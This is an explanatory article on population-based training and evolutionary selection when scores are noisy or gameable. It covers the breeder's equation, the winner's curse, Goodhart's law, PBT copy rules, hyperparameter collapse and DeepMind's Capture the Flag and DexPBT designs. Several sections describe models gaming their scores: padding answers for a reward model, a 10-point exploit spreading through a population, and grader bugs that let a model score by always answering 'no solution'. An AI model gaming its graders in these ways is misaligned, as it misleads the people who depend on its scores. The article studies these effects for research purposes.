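# Copying the top performers in population-based training when scores are noisy or can be gamed

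## What copying the best members does when the score is imperfect

Population-based training builds a machine-learning system by training many versions side by side, scoring them at intervals, and replacing low-scoring versions with copies of high-scoring ones. Evolutionary algorithms, an older family of methods, do the same with designs, programs or lists of numbers. DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, published the best-known algorithm of this kind for neural networks in 2017. In some newer systems, a language model writes the changes made to each copy.

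All these methods depend on a score, which is only an estimate of what the designer wants. A version can score well because it is good, because the test happened to suit it, or because it exploits a weakness in the scoring. Copies keep some of these advantages and lose others. We can calculate how much of each they keep using fairly simple statistics, much of it from plant and animal breeding.

Suppose a population of ten language models, called members, is learning to answer customers' questions. Every night an automatic grader marks each member's answers to fifty questions, and the average mark is that member's selection score. In the copy step, the training program keeps the two members with the highest scores and overwrites the other eight with copies of them, four of each. (Papers on population-based training call this step "exploit", but the term doesn't refer to exploiting a flaw.)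 In the mutation step, or "explore", the program changes each copy slightly, for instance by altering how fast it learns. Without this step, the population would contain only two different models.

Copying only from a fixed top fraction, here the top 20%, is called truncation selection. Tournament selection instead draws a few members at random and copies the best of them. Miller and Goldberg built an early model of how noisy scores change its selection pressure in *Genetic Algorithms, Tournament Selection, and the Effects of Noise*.

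### Three parts of a score

A member's selection score is a sum:

$$\text{selection score} = \text{true quality} + \text{gaming} + \text{noise}$$

True quality is how well the member does what the designer wants, averaged over every question customers might ask. Noise is the part of the score that depends on whether that night's fifty questions happened to suit the member. Gaming is whatever raises the score without improving the answers.

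A score can be gamed without any intent to deceive. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), a study of models that learn to predict human ratings, gives answer length as a possible example. Informative answers tend to be both good and long, so such a model may learn to reward length. Selecting for high scores would then produce longer answers that are no better.

A copy of a network has the same weights as its parent, so it answers as well as the parent did and pads its answers as much. It does not inherit the parent's luck, because the next fifty questions are different and chance affects each copy's score separately. *Selection of the fittest or selection of the luckiest* (Talyigás, Paparella and colleagues, 2026) presents a formal model of evolution that makes the same distinction. Offspring inherit a number from the parent with a small mutation, chance adds a new error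 in every generation, and selection acts on the sum of the inherited number and the error.

The questions have to be new each night. If the grader reuses the same fifty, a member that happens to suit them keeps its advantage, and its copies inherit that advantage just as they would inherit a way of gaming the score.

### The breeder's equation

Breeders have a formula for how much of a lead survives. Suppose the selected parents exceed the average of their generation by $S$, the selection differential. Their offspring then exceed that old average by

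$$R = h^2 S$$

where $h^2$, the heritability, is the share of the differences in score that parents pass on. The textbook chapter *Short-term Changes in the Mean* finds elements of this breeder's equation in Pearson's writings of 1903 and credits Lush with popularizing it in 1937. In one of its examples a trait averages 30 with a heritability of 0.3, and a breeder picks five parents that average 37. The lead is 7, so the offspring should average 32.1. If the weaker of the five parents have more offspring, the lead has to be weighted accordingly. With the chapter's figures it drops to 4.7 and the expected gain to 1.41, which matters for any algorithm that copies some winners more often than others.

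The equation follows from an argument about sums. Let the three parts of the score be independent and normally distributed (bell-shaped), with a variance of 1 for quality, 1 for gaming and 4 for noise. A normal variable with variance 4 behaves exactly like the sum of four independent normal variables with variance 1. So the score is a sum of six pieces that are statistically alike. If a member scores 3 points above average, no piece has a better claim to those points than another, and each accounts for half a point on average. Two of the six pieces, quality and gaming, go into the copy. Copies therefore keep a third of their parents' lead, and averaging over all selected members gives $R = S/3$. With other variances the same reasoning gives

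$$h^2 = \frac{\text{variance of quality} + \text{variance of gaming}}{\text{variance of the score}}$$

To find the gain in quality alone, put only the variance of quality on top.

Animals pass on only part of what their genes contribute to a trait, because mating reshuffles the genes. A copied network passes on everything, as a cloned plant does. According to the chapter, clones respond to a single round of selection at least as strongly as mating animals do, but this does not last. Selection quickly uses up the differences among clones, and only mutation creates new differences.

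### The winner's curse

The best member's score is too high on average, even if the test is fair to every member. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) showed this for decision analysis, where an analyst estimates the value of several options and recommends the one with the highest estimate. The more common name, winner's curse, comes from auctions, where the highest bidder tends to be someone who overestimated the prize. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) treats both curses and the breeder's equation as instances of one effect, the upward bias of the best of several noisy estimates.

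*Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) proves that the highest measured score in a population does not, on average, understate the long-run score of the member that earned it. Suppose A is the member with the highest measured score and B is the member that would rank first over endless testing (they may be the same). A's measured score is at least as high as B's, and its long-run score is no higher than B's. A's overstatement, meaning its measured score minus its long-run score, is therefore at least as large as B's. If the test is fair, B's overstatement averages zero, because the test result wasn't used to decide which member was B. A's overstatement must therefore average zero or more.

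The size of the overstatement depends on the number of candidates and how much their true quality differs. For equally good options with independent normal errors, Smith and Winkler put the average overstatement at 0.85 standard deviations of the error with three options and 1.54 with ten. If the ten language models were all equally good and luck on a given night varied their scores with a standard deviation of 4 marks, the top score would be about 6 marks too high on average.

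Real differences between options shrink the bias, though more slowly than the 2006 paper reported. *Correction to: The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) fixes an error in that paper's simulation. For three options spaced one standard deviation apart, the overstatement is 0.54, not 0.22, and the highest estimate belongs to the best option 73% of the time. Shared errors also help, because an easy set of questions that raises every member's marks equally leaves the ranking unchanged.

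Smith and Winkler propose mixing each estimate with a prior expectation, which pulls high scores back towards the average. In the breeder's terms, this means multiplying a member's lead by the heritability. Ben-Haim asks where the probabilities for this calculation would come from. If noise is equally large for every member, the correction also shrinks all leads by the same factor. The reported result is then less inflated, but the ranking doesn't change, so the algorithm copies the same members as before.

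Scoring the winner on held-out questions, which were never used to choose which members to copy, also removes the inflation due to luck from its reported result. If the same grader marks the answers, any inflation from gaming that grader remains.

### A worked example

Suppose true quality and gaming each have a standard deviation of 1 in a large population, and noise has a standard deviation of 2. The variances are 1, 1 and 4, as above, so the score has a variance of 6 and a standard deviation of 2.45. In a normal distribution, the top 20% of members lie on average 1.40 standard deviations above the mean (1.27 for the top 25% and 2.06 for the top 5%). The selected members therefore score on average 1.40 × 2.45 = 3.43 points above the population mean. Quality accounts for a sixth of that lead, or 0.57 points, gaming for another 0.57, and noise for the remaining 2.29.

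When the copies take a fresh test, their lead drops from 3.43 to 1.14, before any effect of mutation. Only half of the remaining lead is quality, so a lead that persists on a retest can still overstate how much better the copies are.

Now suppose the designer tests every member 16 times on fresh questions and averages the results. The standard deviation of the noise falls by a factor of four, to 0.5.

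| | One test | Average of 16 tests | Endless testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of the score | 2.45 | 1.50 | 1.41 |
| Lead of the top 20% in score | 3.43 | 2.10 | 1.98 |
| – from quality | 0.57 | 0.93 | 0.99 |
| – from gaming | 0.57 | 0.93 | 0.99 |
| – from luck | 2.29 | 0.23 | 0 |

More testing removes nearly all the luck from the scores and raises the selected members' lead in quality over the population average by more than half. It also raises their lead in gaming by the same proportion. The ratio of the two leads equals the ratio of the variances of quality and gaming, which does not depend on noise, so retesting cannot change it.

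Removing gaming from the score helps more when each member is tested more times. With one test per member, removing all gaming would raise the lead in quality only slightly, from 0.57 to 0.63, because luck affects the scores so much. With 16 tests, it would raise the lead from 0.93 to 1.25.

The comparison also leaves out the computation used for testing, and 16 tests take 16 times as much as one. With a fixed amount of computation, a designer who tests each member more often has fewer members to choose from.

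### What the arithmetic assumes

The example assumes that quality and gaming are independent, but they may well not be. If gaming tends to come at the expense of quality, with a correlation of −0.5, the lead in quality after 16 tests falls from 0.93 to 0.63. If gaming also varies much more than quality does, the selected members can be worse than the population average. If the correlation is positive, so that more capable members also tend to be better at gaming, the lead in quality grows.

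Even if quality and gaming are independent in the starting population, they become negatively correlated among the selected members, because a member that games less needs higher quality to reach the top 20%. In the 16-test example, this correlation is −0.53. The next copy step then has smaller differences between members to select on until mutation adds new ones, so multiplying the first round's gain by the number of rounds overestimates the total gain.

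Another assumption is that both inherited parts survive copying intact. Mutation can damage either part, and may damage one more than the other. If it damages a skill more easily than a crude habit such as padding, the mix shifts towards gaming over the generations, even when both parts start with the same variance.

Some members' scores may also be noisier than others'. *The Effects of Selection on Noisy Fitness Optimization* finds that the "winner" in a population depends on the selection rule, especially when some members are riskier than others. In the one-test example, a member with average quality and average gaming reaches the top 20% about 15% of the time. If the spread of its luck is doubled, it does so about 30% of the time. If erratic behaviour is a property of the network, its copies inherit it.

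### Goodhart's law

The broader name for this problem is Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) quotes its usual wording: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial mechanisms behind it.

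Regressional Goodhart occurs when the measure equals the goal plus random error, so selecting for high values of the measure also selects for high values of the error. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of choosing basketball players by height alone. Manheim and Garrabrant consider this effect unavoidable with any inexact measure, while *Embedded Agency* presents it as the easiest of the four types to overcome, using the Bayesian correction described above.

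Under the taxonomy's definition, a single copy step that picks up independent, normally distributed gaming is also regressional Goodhart, because it selects for the difference between measure and goal, whatever that difference consists of. But copies inherit gaming, so the next copy step starts from a population that already has more of it and selects for it again. No single category in the taxonomy covers this. The closest is extremal Goodhart, in which selection pushes a system into a region where measure and goal are no longer related as they were before. For example, a few more sentences probably add information to a short answer but probably don't to one of two thousand words, and a grader that learned from short answers will reward them in both.

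Assuming that errors are normally distributed may understate the harm from gaming. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* shows that normally distributed errors produce only a weak Goodhart effect. But if extreme errors are common enough (specifically, if the error follows a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's), the very highest scores go with lower quality.

A single strong exploit has a similar effect on a population. Suppose one member in a hundred finds a trick worth 10 points, and members otherwise differ only in quality and luck, as in the one-test example. Practically every member with the trick lands in the top 20%. Each selected member fills five places after copying, so the trick spreads from 1% of the population to 5% after one copy step and 25% after two. Members with the trick then fill the whole top 20%, and the third step spreads it to everyone.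 After that, the ranking depends on quality and luck again, but every score is 10 points too high. A lucky test worth the same 10 points would get a member through one copy step, but its copies would start the next test without that luck.

When the members themselves learn to raise the score, adversarial Goodhart also applies. One form of it is the cobra effect, in which an agent with an incentive to raise the measure changes something that affects it and that the designer had assumed was fixed. The name comes from a possibly invented story about a colonial bounty on dead cobras that led people to breed them. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) reserved the word "adversarial" for policies that actively manipulate the measure. It judged the models in its experiments too weak to do so, but expected that later ones might. If a behavior raises a member's score, the copies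 inherit it whether the member worked it out for itself or fell into it by chance.

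## DeepMind's population-based training and its preference for quick gains

Training a neural network means adjusting millions of numbers, called weights, in small steps, each in a direction that improves some objective. People choose the training procedure's settings, called hyperparameters, such as the learning rate, which controls the size of the steps. The best settings often change during training, but the number of possible schedules grows exponentially with the number of steps, so researchers usually settle for a constant or a simple formula. In *Population Based Training of Neural Networks*, Jaderberg, Dalibard and colleagues (2017) proposed finding a schedule in the time of a single training run by training networks side by side and letting them copy one another.

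### The algorithm step by step

Every member has its own weights, hyperparameters and latest score. The members run in parallel without waiting for each other, and each one repeats this loop:

1. Train: adjust the weights by gradient steps, using the current hyperparameters.
2. Evaluate: compute a score for the current weights.
3. Check whether enough training has passed since the last change. The interval was 2,000 steps for translation networks and between 1 and 10 million steps of play for game agents.
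4. Copy: compare scores with the rest of the population and, if the copy rule says so, take over the weights and hyperparameters of a better member.
5. Mutate: after a copy, change the hyperparameters, for example by multiplying each by 0.8 or 1.2.
6. Evaluate again, and record the new score.

When training ends, the algorithm returns the weights with the highest score in the population.

Mutation changes only the hyperparameters, so at step 6 the copy still has the same weights as its parent. On a fixed validation set it therefore gets the same score, including any part of that score that was due to luck.

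### Why copy the weights as well

Hyperparameters that suit a half-trained network may be wrong for one that has just started, so copying them is of limited use without the matching weights. Copying both lets a weak member continue training from where the strong one is. It also lets the algorithm try new hyperparameters on partly trained networks instead of starting from scratch each time.

Jaderberg and colleagues tested the effects of copying weights and copying hyperparameters separately, with 20 agents on each of four levels of DeepMind Lab, a set of tasks in 3D environments. On one maze level, the agents scored 82.2 with no copying, 81.5 when they copied only hyperparameters, 74.2 when they copied only weights and 96.1 when they copied both. Copying both scored highest on three of the four levels. Copying only weights scored lower than no copying on two of the four levels.

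Copying weights also spreads a useful kind of luck. An agent that happens to find a reward early learns from it, and what it learns stays in its weights. Jaderberg and colleagues credit part of their gains to spreading this "exploration luck" through the population. Unlike the evaluation noise described in the previous section, exploration luck makes the agent better, and its copies inherit the improvement.

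Xu, Petrenko and colleagues (2026) found something similar with language models. In *Population-Based Post-Training for Large Language Models*, they trained populations of eight models on tasks such as puzzles, mathematics and coding, using reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error from a reward. In one experiment they merged the population's final hyperparameters into a single fixed setting and trained eight new models with it. These models did better than models trained with the original settings, but worse than the population.

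### How the copy rules handle noise

Truncation selection in the 2017 algorithm is gentler than in the nightly example of the previous section. A member in the bottom 20% copies a random member of the top 20%, and the middle 60% continue unchanged. Copying doesn't depend on how far apart the scores are, so even members that are all equally good still overwrite each other by luck.

In a binary tournament, each member draws another at random and copies it if the other's score is even slightly higher. In a large population with normally distributed scores, where all members update at once, a tournament and truncation selection both raise the average score by about 0.56 standard deviations. In the one-test example above, that would be 1.37 points, of which 0.23 are true quality. But the tournament overwrites half of the members and truncation only a fifth, so the tournament reduces variety faster.

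T-test selection requires more evidence. The member again draws another at random, but compares each member's last ten episodes (complete plays of a game) using Welch's t-test, which checks whether two averages differ by more than chance would explain. It copies the other member only if that member's average is higher and the difference passes the test. With a 5% threshold and two agents whose rewards vary equally, the averages must differ by about 0.94 standard deviations of a single episode's reward. Luck seldom produces such a large gap, but the rule also ignores smaller real improvements. The test also can't distinguish skill from a trick that raises the reward in every episode.

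Xu and colleagues found validation scores so noisy that they set even stricter conditions for replacing a member. A member copies another's weights only if it is in the bottom quarter and trails the best member by more than the standard deviation of the population's scores or 5% of the best score, whichever is larger. If it trails by less, it keeps its weights, though its hyperparameters may change.

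In the puzzle experiments, the validation set has 229 puzzles, and each model answers every puzzle twice. At an accuracy near 78%, random variation in a model's answers gives its score a standard deviation of at most about 2 points, and the 5% rule requires a gap of about 4 points before replacing a member's weights. A single unlucky test is therefore unlikely to make a member lose its weights, although the best of eight scores is probably inflated by luck, which makes the gap look bigger.

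The rule for choosing parents is more exposed to luck. Besides the current top 30%, it allows up to ten older checkpoints (saved versions of a model) whose recorded scores match or beat the current best. These scores are among the highest in a long series of tests, so the winner's curse affects them strongly. The 229 puzzles also stay the same throughout, and copies inherit any accidental fit to them.

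### One metric for training, another for selection

Gradient steps require an objective that varies smoothly with the weights, but the copy step only requires a number to rank members by. Jaderberg and colleagues therefore distinguish the training objective, $\hat{Q}$, from the metric the designer cares about, $Q$. The two should be correlated but need not be the same.

Their toy example has two weights, $\theta_0$ and $\theta_1$, and a population of two workers. The goal is to maximise

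$$Q = 1.2 - (\theta_0^2 + \theta_1^2)$$

but the workers don't know this formula and can only follow the gradient of

$$\hat{Q} = 1.2 - (h_0\theta_0^2 + h_1\theta_1^2)$$

where $h_0$ and $h_1$ are hyperparameters. Both workers start with both weights at 0.9, where $Q$ is −0.42. One worker has $h = (1, 0)$ and so shrinks only $\theta_0$. The other has $h = (0, 1)$ and shrinks only $\theta_1$. Left alone, each gets one weight down to zero and leaves the other at 0.9, and $Q$ stops at about 0.4.

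With population-based training, the weaker worker copies the better one's position every four iterations and then slightly changes its direction. A worker that shrinks $\theta_1$ can then continue from a position where $\theta_0$ is already small. The pair reaches the maximum of 1.2. Copying achieves most of the improvement even without the changes in direction, which achieve little on their own.

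In this example, $Q$ is exactly the goal, and the workers can read it without error. In the real experiments, the scores were only estimates of quality. Later designs separated training from selection further, for instance by selecting on match results while the reward evolved. Selection can also favour behaviour that a member's own training objective does not reward.

### What the experiments measured

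The main results compare the best member of a population with the best baseline result. In the game tasks, the baseline was a random search, in which the same number of agents trained with random settings and never copied each other.

| Task | Members | Baseline | Population-based training |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind Lab, 15 levels | 40 | 93% of human score | 106% |
| Atari, 4 games | 80 | 147% of human score | 181% |
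| StarCraft II, 6 mini-games | 30 | 36% of human score | 39% |
| English–German translation, BLEU on test set | 32 | 22.30 | 22.65 |
| Image generation, ImageNet Inception score | 45 | 6.45 | 6.89 |

Population-based training's advantage over random search depended on population size. With ten agents, it did slightly worse than random search on two of the four Atari games. With 80, it did better on all four, and on Ms. Pac-Man it scored 9,001 against random search's 6,506.

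BLEU measures how closely the wording of a translation matches a reference translation. Population-based training ranked its members by BLEU on one set of news texts, *newstest2012*, and the final result comes from another, *newstest2014*. The population beat a heavily tuned baseline by 0.52 points on *newstest2012* (24.23 against 23.71) and by 0.35 on *newstest2014*. The lead may have shrunk partly because the population overfit to the texts used for selection, but the two sets also differ in content and difficulty.

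For image generators, the algorithm selected on one version of the Inception score and the paper reported another, because selecting directly on the reported version could have overfitted it. An Inception score is high when a classifier network confidently assigns each generated image to a class and the images cover many classes. The version used for selection relies on a classifier trained on CIFAR, a collection of small images, while the reported version is the standard one, which uses a classifier trained on ImageNet. The generator with the best CIFAR score had an ImageNet score of 6.89. The highest ImageNet score any generator reached at any point was 7.02, so reporting the peak would have added 0.13 to the result, compared with only 0.03 for the baseline.

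This guard protects against luck and quirks of the CIFAR classifier, but not against a weakness that both classifiers share, such as giving high scores to easily recognised images that don't look natural.

The same experiment compared two of the copy rules. Truncation selection and binary tournaments reached almost the same score on the metric used for selection, 6.80 and 6.77. On the ImageNet version of that metric, truncation led by more, 6.89 to 6.74. That would fit with tournaments following small chance differences in score, but a single task is weak evidence.

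The game agents had no separate test. Selection used their average score over the last ten training episodes, so they had no fixed set of cases to overfit, but the final results came from the same levels used for selection.

### Returning the highest score

The last line of the algorithm picks the member with the highest recorded score, which produces a winner's curse. If 40 equally good agents are each scored by their average reward over ten episodes, the highest average will overstate its agent's quality by about 0.7 standard deviations of a single episode's reward.

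Copying makes the winner's curse worse because it makes the members more alike, and real differences between candidates limit the curse. When Jaderberg and colleagues drew family trees of their Atari and image-generator populations, all the final members descended from a single initial one. The top score among such relatives probably contains more luck than the top score in a random search, where the members differ more. Comparing the two methods' best scores would then slightly favor population-based training, at least where nobody retests the winner.

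Xu and colleagues' results show that the choice of final model can matter little after copying, because the models end up performing almost equally well. On their puzzle benchmark, they averaged each model's scores over the last fifth of training. Among eight models trained independently from well-tuned settings, the one with the best validation average scored 78.0% on the held-out test, compared with an average of 75.4% for all eight. In the population that copied, the corresponding figures were 78.1% and 77.6%. With mutation switched off, they were 77.76% and 77.73%.

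So the best independent model was almost as good as the best model from the population. With poorly chosen starting settings, however, the population's best-validated model scored 76.7% on the test, compared with 45.9% for the best independent model.

### Greed in time

Even with an exact test, the copy step can pick the wrong member, because the test measures how good a member is now and the designer wants the one that will be best at the end of training.

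The learning rate is the clearest case. Lowering it makes a network take smaller steps and settle into the solution it is near. This tends to raise the score at once, even when larger steps could have taken the network to a better solution later. At the next copy step, members that lowered their rate rank above those that kept it high, and the algorithm replaces the lower-ranked members with copies of the higher-ranked ones. The copies inherit the low rate, some mutate to an even lower one, and the cycle repeats. *Multiple-Frequencies Population-Based Training* (Doulazmi, Lehuger and colleagues, 2025) calls this hyperparameter collapse.

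The member that lowered its learning rate does perform better at this point in training, so its lead is not due to luck or gaming. Testing it more often would only make the algorithm more likely to copy it.

Doulazmi and colleagues measured how much this preference for quick gains lowers reward on five simulated robots that learn to move. Each population had 32 agents, copied agents every million training steps, and tuned two hyperparameters. The table gives the best agent's reward, averaged over seven runs after dropping the highest and lowest quarter of results. MF-PBT is their own method, described below.

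| Robot | Random search, 50M steps | PBT, 50M | MF-PBT, 50M | Random search, 1B steps | PBT, 1B | MF-PBT, 1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid | 9,021 | 8,348 | 9,266 | 17,713 | 16,171 | 23,793 |
| Hopper | 2,437 | 2,542 | 2,579 | 2,498 | 2,519 | 2,819 |
| Ant | 6,858 | 6,820 | 7,115 | 9,050 | 7,900 | 9,654 |
| HalfCheetah | 4,906 | 4,914 | 5,154 | 5,503 | 5,143 | 5,837 |
| Walker2D | 3,309 | 3,822 | 3,852 | 7,005 | 3,870 | 9,545 |

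After 50 million steps, ordinary population-based training (PBT) was ahead of random search on three robots. After a billion, it was ahead only on Hopper, and barely. On Walker2D, PBT gained almost nothing in the last 950 million steps, while random search's reward more than doubled. Lucky scores can't explain much of this, because every score is an average over 512 episodes. With 32 equally good agents, the top score would exceed their true average by only about 0.09 times the standard deviation of single-episode scores.

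In one Humanoid run, PBT stopped improving after 340 million steps. Agents in this task can get stuck in behaviors that earn reward but lead to nothing better, such as running on one leg. An agent that tries to change such a behavior loses reward for a while, and because PBT copies top performers over weaker ones every million steps, the agent is likely to be overwritten before the change raises its reward.

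Lowering the learning rate too early is only part of the problem. Doulazmi and colleagues also ran populations in which every agent kept the same default hyperparameters and copied only weights. On some robots, these populations still did worse than agents trained separately, because repeated copying had filled the population with near-identical agents stuck in the same place. The paper calls this diversity collapse. On HalfCheetah and Walker2D, however, copying with fixed hyperparameters beat separate training, and letting the algorithm tune the hyperparameters made the results worse.

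### Giving slow starters more time

Dalibard and Jaderberg, who both worked on the 2017 paper, addressed the problem in *Faster Improvement Rate Population Based Training* (2021). Their method, FIRE PBT, divides the members into sub-populations. One ranks its members by current score, as before. The others rank theirs by how fast they are improving, which the method estimates by training additional networks called evaluators. The idea is that if two networks perform equally well and train with similar hyperparameters, the one that is improving faster will end up better.

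FIRE PBT outperformed PBT on ImageNet, an image recognition benchmark, and matched networks trained with a learning-rate schedule that experts had tuned by hand.

Improvement is also harder to measure than current performance. The difference between two independent scores has twice the noise variance of either, so the method needs evaluations with less noise or smoothed learning curves. Improvement rate is still a proxy for long-term performance. Doulazmi and colleagues consider the assumption behind it quite strong and argue that measuring long-term performance directly is the best way to judge it.

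Their method, MF-PBT, therefore lets some agents train for longer between copies. It splits 32 agents into four groups of eight. One group copies every 1 million steps, and the others every 10, 25 and 50 million. Agents can also move between groups. If an agent from a slower group outscores a weak agent in a faster group, this suggests that the faster group has been greedy, and the weak agent copies both the winner's weights and its hyperparameters. If an agent from a faster group outscores one in a slower group, the slower group's agent copies only the weights, so that a prematurely low learning rate doesn't spread. Removing this asymmetry made little difference on Hopper but lowered results on most of the other robots, especially Humanoid.

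As the table shows, MF-PBT had the highest average reward on all five robots at both points in training. But the experiments cover only simulated robots and two hyperparameters, both chosen because they are prone to collapse. They also don't include FIRE PBT, so we don't know whether it works better than MF-PBT. Doulazmi and colleagues left it out because it has no public code, its paper omits details such as how it smooths the learning curves, and its ImageNet experiment takes 200 days of computing on one of Google's specialised chips.

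*Regularized Evolutionary Population-Based Training* (Liang, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2021) introduces EPBT, a method that addresses overfitting during the search. EPBT evolves the training objective while the networks train. It adds distillation, in which a network learns partly from another network's outputs instead of only from the labels, and novelty pulsation, which switches a preference for unusual members on and off. On two image classification benchmarks, EPBT learned faster and more accurately. The preference for novelty may keep some slow starters in the population, but EPBT doesn't estimate how well they would do later.

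### When greed is the better choice

Slower copying wastes computation because bad members survive longer. In Doulazmi and colleagues' tests, the best single copying interval for the whole population was 50 million steps for Humanoid and 25 million for HalfCheetah. A designer can't know the best interval without running the comparison.

In *To be greedy, or not to be*, Chebykin, Alderliesten and Bosman (2025) compared five variants of population-based training on image classification and reinforcement learning. Some variants replace random mutation with Bayesian optimisation, which uses a statistical model of past results to choose the next hyperparameters. These tended to be greedier, favouring short-term gains more than the others did. That helped where short-term gains led to better final results and hurt where they didn't, and no variant was best in both situations.

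Chebykin and colleagues also correct an earlier claim that the Bayesian variants are guaranteed to approach the results of the optimal schedule in the long run. They argue that these variants instead approach the results of the greedy schedule, which gains the most at each step. A smarter search for hyperparameters would then only find the greedy schedule more efficiently. Doulazmi and colleagues' experiments are consistent with this. PB2, a Bayesian variant, matched or beat ordinary PBT on most robots but fell behind random search in the long run.

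The same group followed this up with *Iterated Population Based Training with Task-Agnostic Restarts* (Chebykin, Alderliesten and Bosman, 2025). They treat the interval between hyperparameter updates as a setting that can substantially affect every variant, and their method uses restarts to adjust it automatically.

It isn't clear how much the preference for quick gains harms the training of language models. In one of Xu and colleagues' puzzle runs, the learning rate rose before it fell, so it didn't collapse immediately. But their main comparisons stop after 66 or 90 hours of training per model, and the robots' results reversed only in long runs. Their algorithm also compares members after equal computing time, which is fair to settings that make each step take less time but again favours whatever improves fastest per hour.

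Waiting longer between copy steps doesn't prevent gaming, because a member that exploits the grader keeps its advantage. Xu and colleagues dealt with this by repairing the graders. In one puzzle family, a bug had let in so many unsolvable puzzles that a model could earn about half the points by always answering "no solution". In two arithmetic games, the grader accepted operators that the rules forbid. The same graders determined both the training reward and the selection score, so a model that learned either trick would also have ranked higher at the copy step.

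## Capture the Flag, Waymo and robot hands: choosing the score to select on

A designer can rank members on a score other than the training reward, so that flaws in the reward don't also determine which members are copied. This matters most when the mutation step can change the reward itself.

### Rewards that evolve

In the video game Capture the Flag, two teams try to carry each other's flag back to their own base, and the team with more captures after five minutes wins. *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning* (Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2018) trained a population of 30 agents to play it two against two on randomly generated maps, using only screen pixels and the game's points.

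An agent takes 4,500 actions in a match, and it is hard to tell from a win or a loss which ones were good. Agents rewarded only for winning learned nothing. DeepMind therefore gave each agent a table of 13 internal rewards, one for each kind of event that earns points in the game. These events include picking up the flag and tagging an opponent, which sends that player back to base. Reinforcement learning trains the agent to collect as much internal reward as possible. After a copy, the mutation step has a 5% chance of moving a value in the table up or down by 20%.

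Suppose the copy step ranked agents by the internal reward they collect. If a mutation raised an agent's reward for picking up the flag by 20%, its total would go up even though it played exactly as before. Its copies would inherit the new reward table, and another mutation could raise the value again. After ten such increases, each pickup would count for about six times as much. The initial tables would add to the problem because their values are drawn at random between 0.1 and 10, so one agent could get 100 times as much reward as another for the same event. Running more matches wouldn't reveal this kind of score gaming.

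DeepMind's copy step ranks agents by their estimated chance of winning instead. A larger reward in an agent's table then helps the agent only if training on it leads to more wins. Early in training, the tables gave a large reward for picking up the opponents' flag. Later this reward shrank, while the reward for tagging an opponent and the penalty for conceding a capture doubled.

### Estimating who would win

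The chance of winning comes from Elo ratings, a system developed for chess in which the difference between two ratings determines the expected result. The training program fits the ratings to the results of training matches. For the copy step, it estimates how often a team of two copies of agent $i$ would beat a team of two copies of agent $j$:

$$P = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-2(r_i - r_j)/400}}$$

where $r_i$ and $r_j$ are the two agents' ratings. Simply counting wins wouldn't work, because the program prefers to match agents of similar skill, so strong and weak agents both win about half of their matches.

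The 2 in the formula comes from assuming that a team's strength is the sum of its players' strengths. Four different members play in each training match, so training never includes the two-copy teams whose results the formula estimates. The formula overrates an agent that is a good teammate for others but gets in the way of its own copy.

The program periodically compares each agent with another one drawn at random. The weaker agent probably copies the better one only if the better one has at least a 70% estimated chance of winning, which corresponds to a lead of about 74 rating points. The paper says copying happens if "the estimated win probability of an agent" is below 70%, but at least one agent in any pair has a probability of 50% or less, so the literal rule would require no margin.

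How well such a margin protects against luck depends on the number of matches behind the ratings. If two agents are equally good and there are no draws, the chance that one of them wins at least seven out of ten matches is about 34%, while the chance that one wins at least 70 out of 100 is less than one in ten thousand. However, the program can't just keep adding up old results, because the agents are still learning and older matches may not reflect how well they play now. After a mutation, an agent's rewards and settings stay fixed for 1,000 games, which gives the new rewards time to affect how it plays.

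### What the evolved rewards added

Jaderberg and colleagues trained versions of the system with some parts removed to find out which parts mattered. One test measured the average number of flags, over 10,000 matches, that two copies of an agent could collect on unfamiliar maps with no opponents.

| Version | Flags per match |
|---|---|
| One agent playing against itself, Quake's standard points as reward | 9 |
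| Population, Quake's standard points as reward | 14 |
| Population, evolved rewards | 23 |
| Population, evolved rewards, network working at two timescales | 37 |

The second and third versions both used match results to decide which agents to copy and differed only in the training reward, so evolving the reward accounts for the increase from 14 to 23. The winner's curse can't explain the difference, because the agents were neither trained nor selected on this variant of the game. But the test measures navigation and cooperation, and an agent also needs to deal with opponents to win real matches.

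None of these versions ranked agents by their own internal reward. The arithmetic above is a strong argument against doing so, but we don't know how quickly the rewards would have inflated in practice.

According to DeepMind's blog post *Capture the Flag* (Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2019), the complete system reached an Elo rating near 1,600 in full matches, above that of strong human players. The agent that trained against itself with Quake's points as its reward stayed below strong human players. The two agents differ in several ways, so the gap between their ratings doesn't show how much the evolved rewards contributed.

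### Robot hands

*DexPBT* (Petrenko, Allshire and colleagues, 2023) separates the two scores in a similar way for simulated robot arms with four-fingered hands. In the hardest task, the robot has to grasp an object and move it to one position and orientation after another. During training, the agent earns reward in stages for moving its hand towards the object, lifting the object, bringing it closer to the target and finally reaching the target, and loses some for moving its joints fast. It earns reward for getting closer only when it beats its closest distance so far in that attempt, so it can't keep collecting reward by hovering near the target.

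Five weights set how much reward the agent gets at different stages, and the mutation step changes these weights. The copy step uses the agent's number of consecutive successes instead of this reward.

Counting successes is not quite enough, because the agents don't all face the same test. At first, an attempt at this task succeeds if the object is within 7.5 cm of its target. When an agent manages more than three successes in a row, the training program tightens the tolerance by 10%, and it continues until the tolerance is 1 cm. An agent that is still at a loose tolerance can more easily build up a long streak. For an agent with tolerance $\varepsilon$ (in cm) and $N$ successes, the selection score is therefore

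$$\frac{7.5 - \varepsilon}{6.5} + 0.01N$$

until the agent reaches 1 cm, and $1 + N$ after that. An agent with two successes at 3 cm scores 0.71, and one with six successes at 5 cm scores only 0.44. If the copy step had used successes alone, it would have ranked them the other way round.

A lucky streak can still raise an agent's score permanently, because the tolerance never loosens once it has tightened. Each agent practises in 8,192 simulations at once, which should keep this effect small. Petrenko and colleagues also take the score directly from training instead of running a separate test. They wait for 200 million steps before allowing any copying, so that the population doesn't fill up with copies of "one particularly lucky seed".

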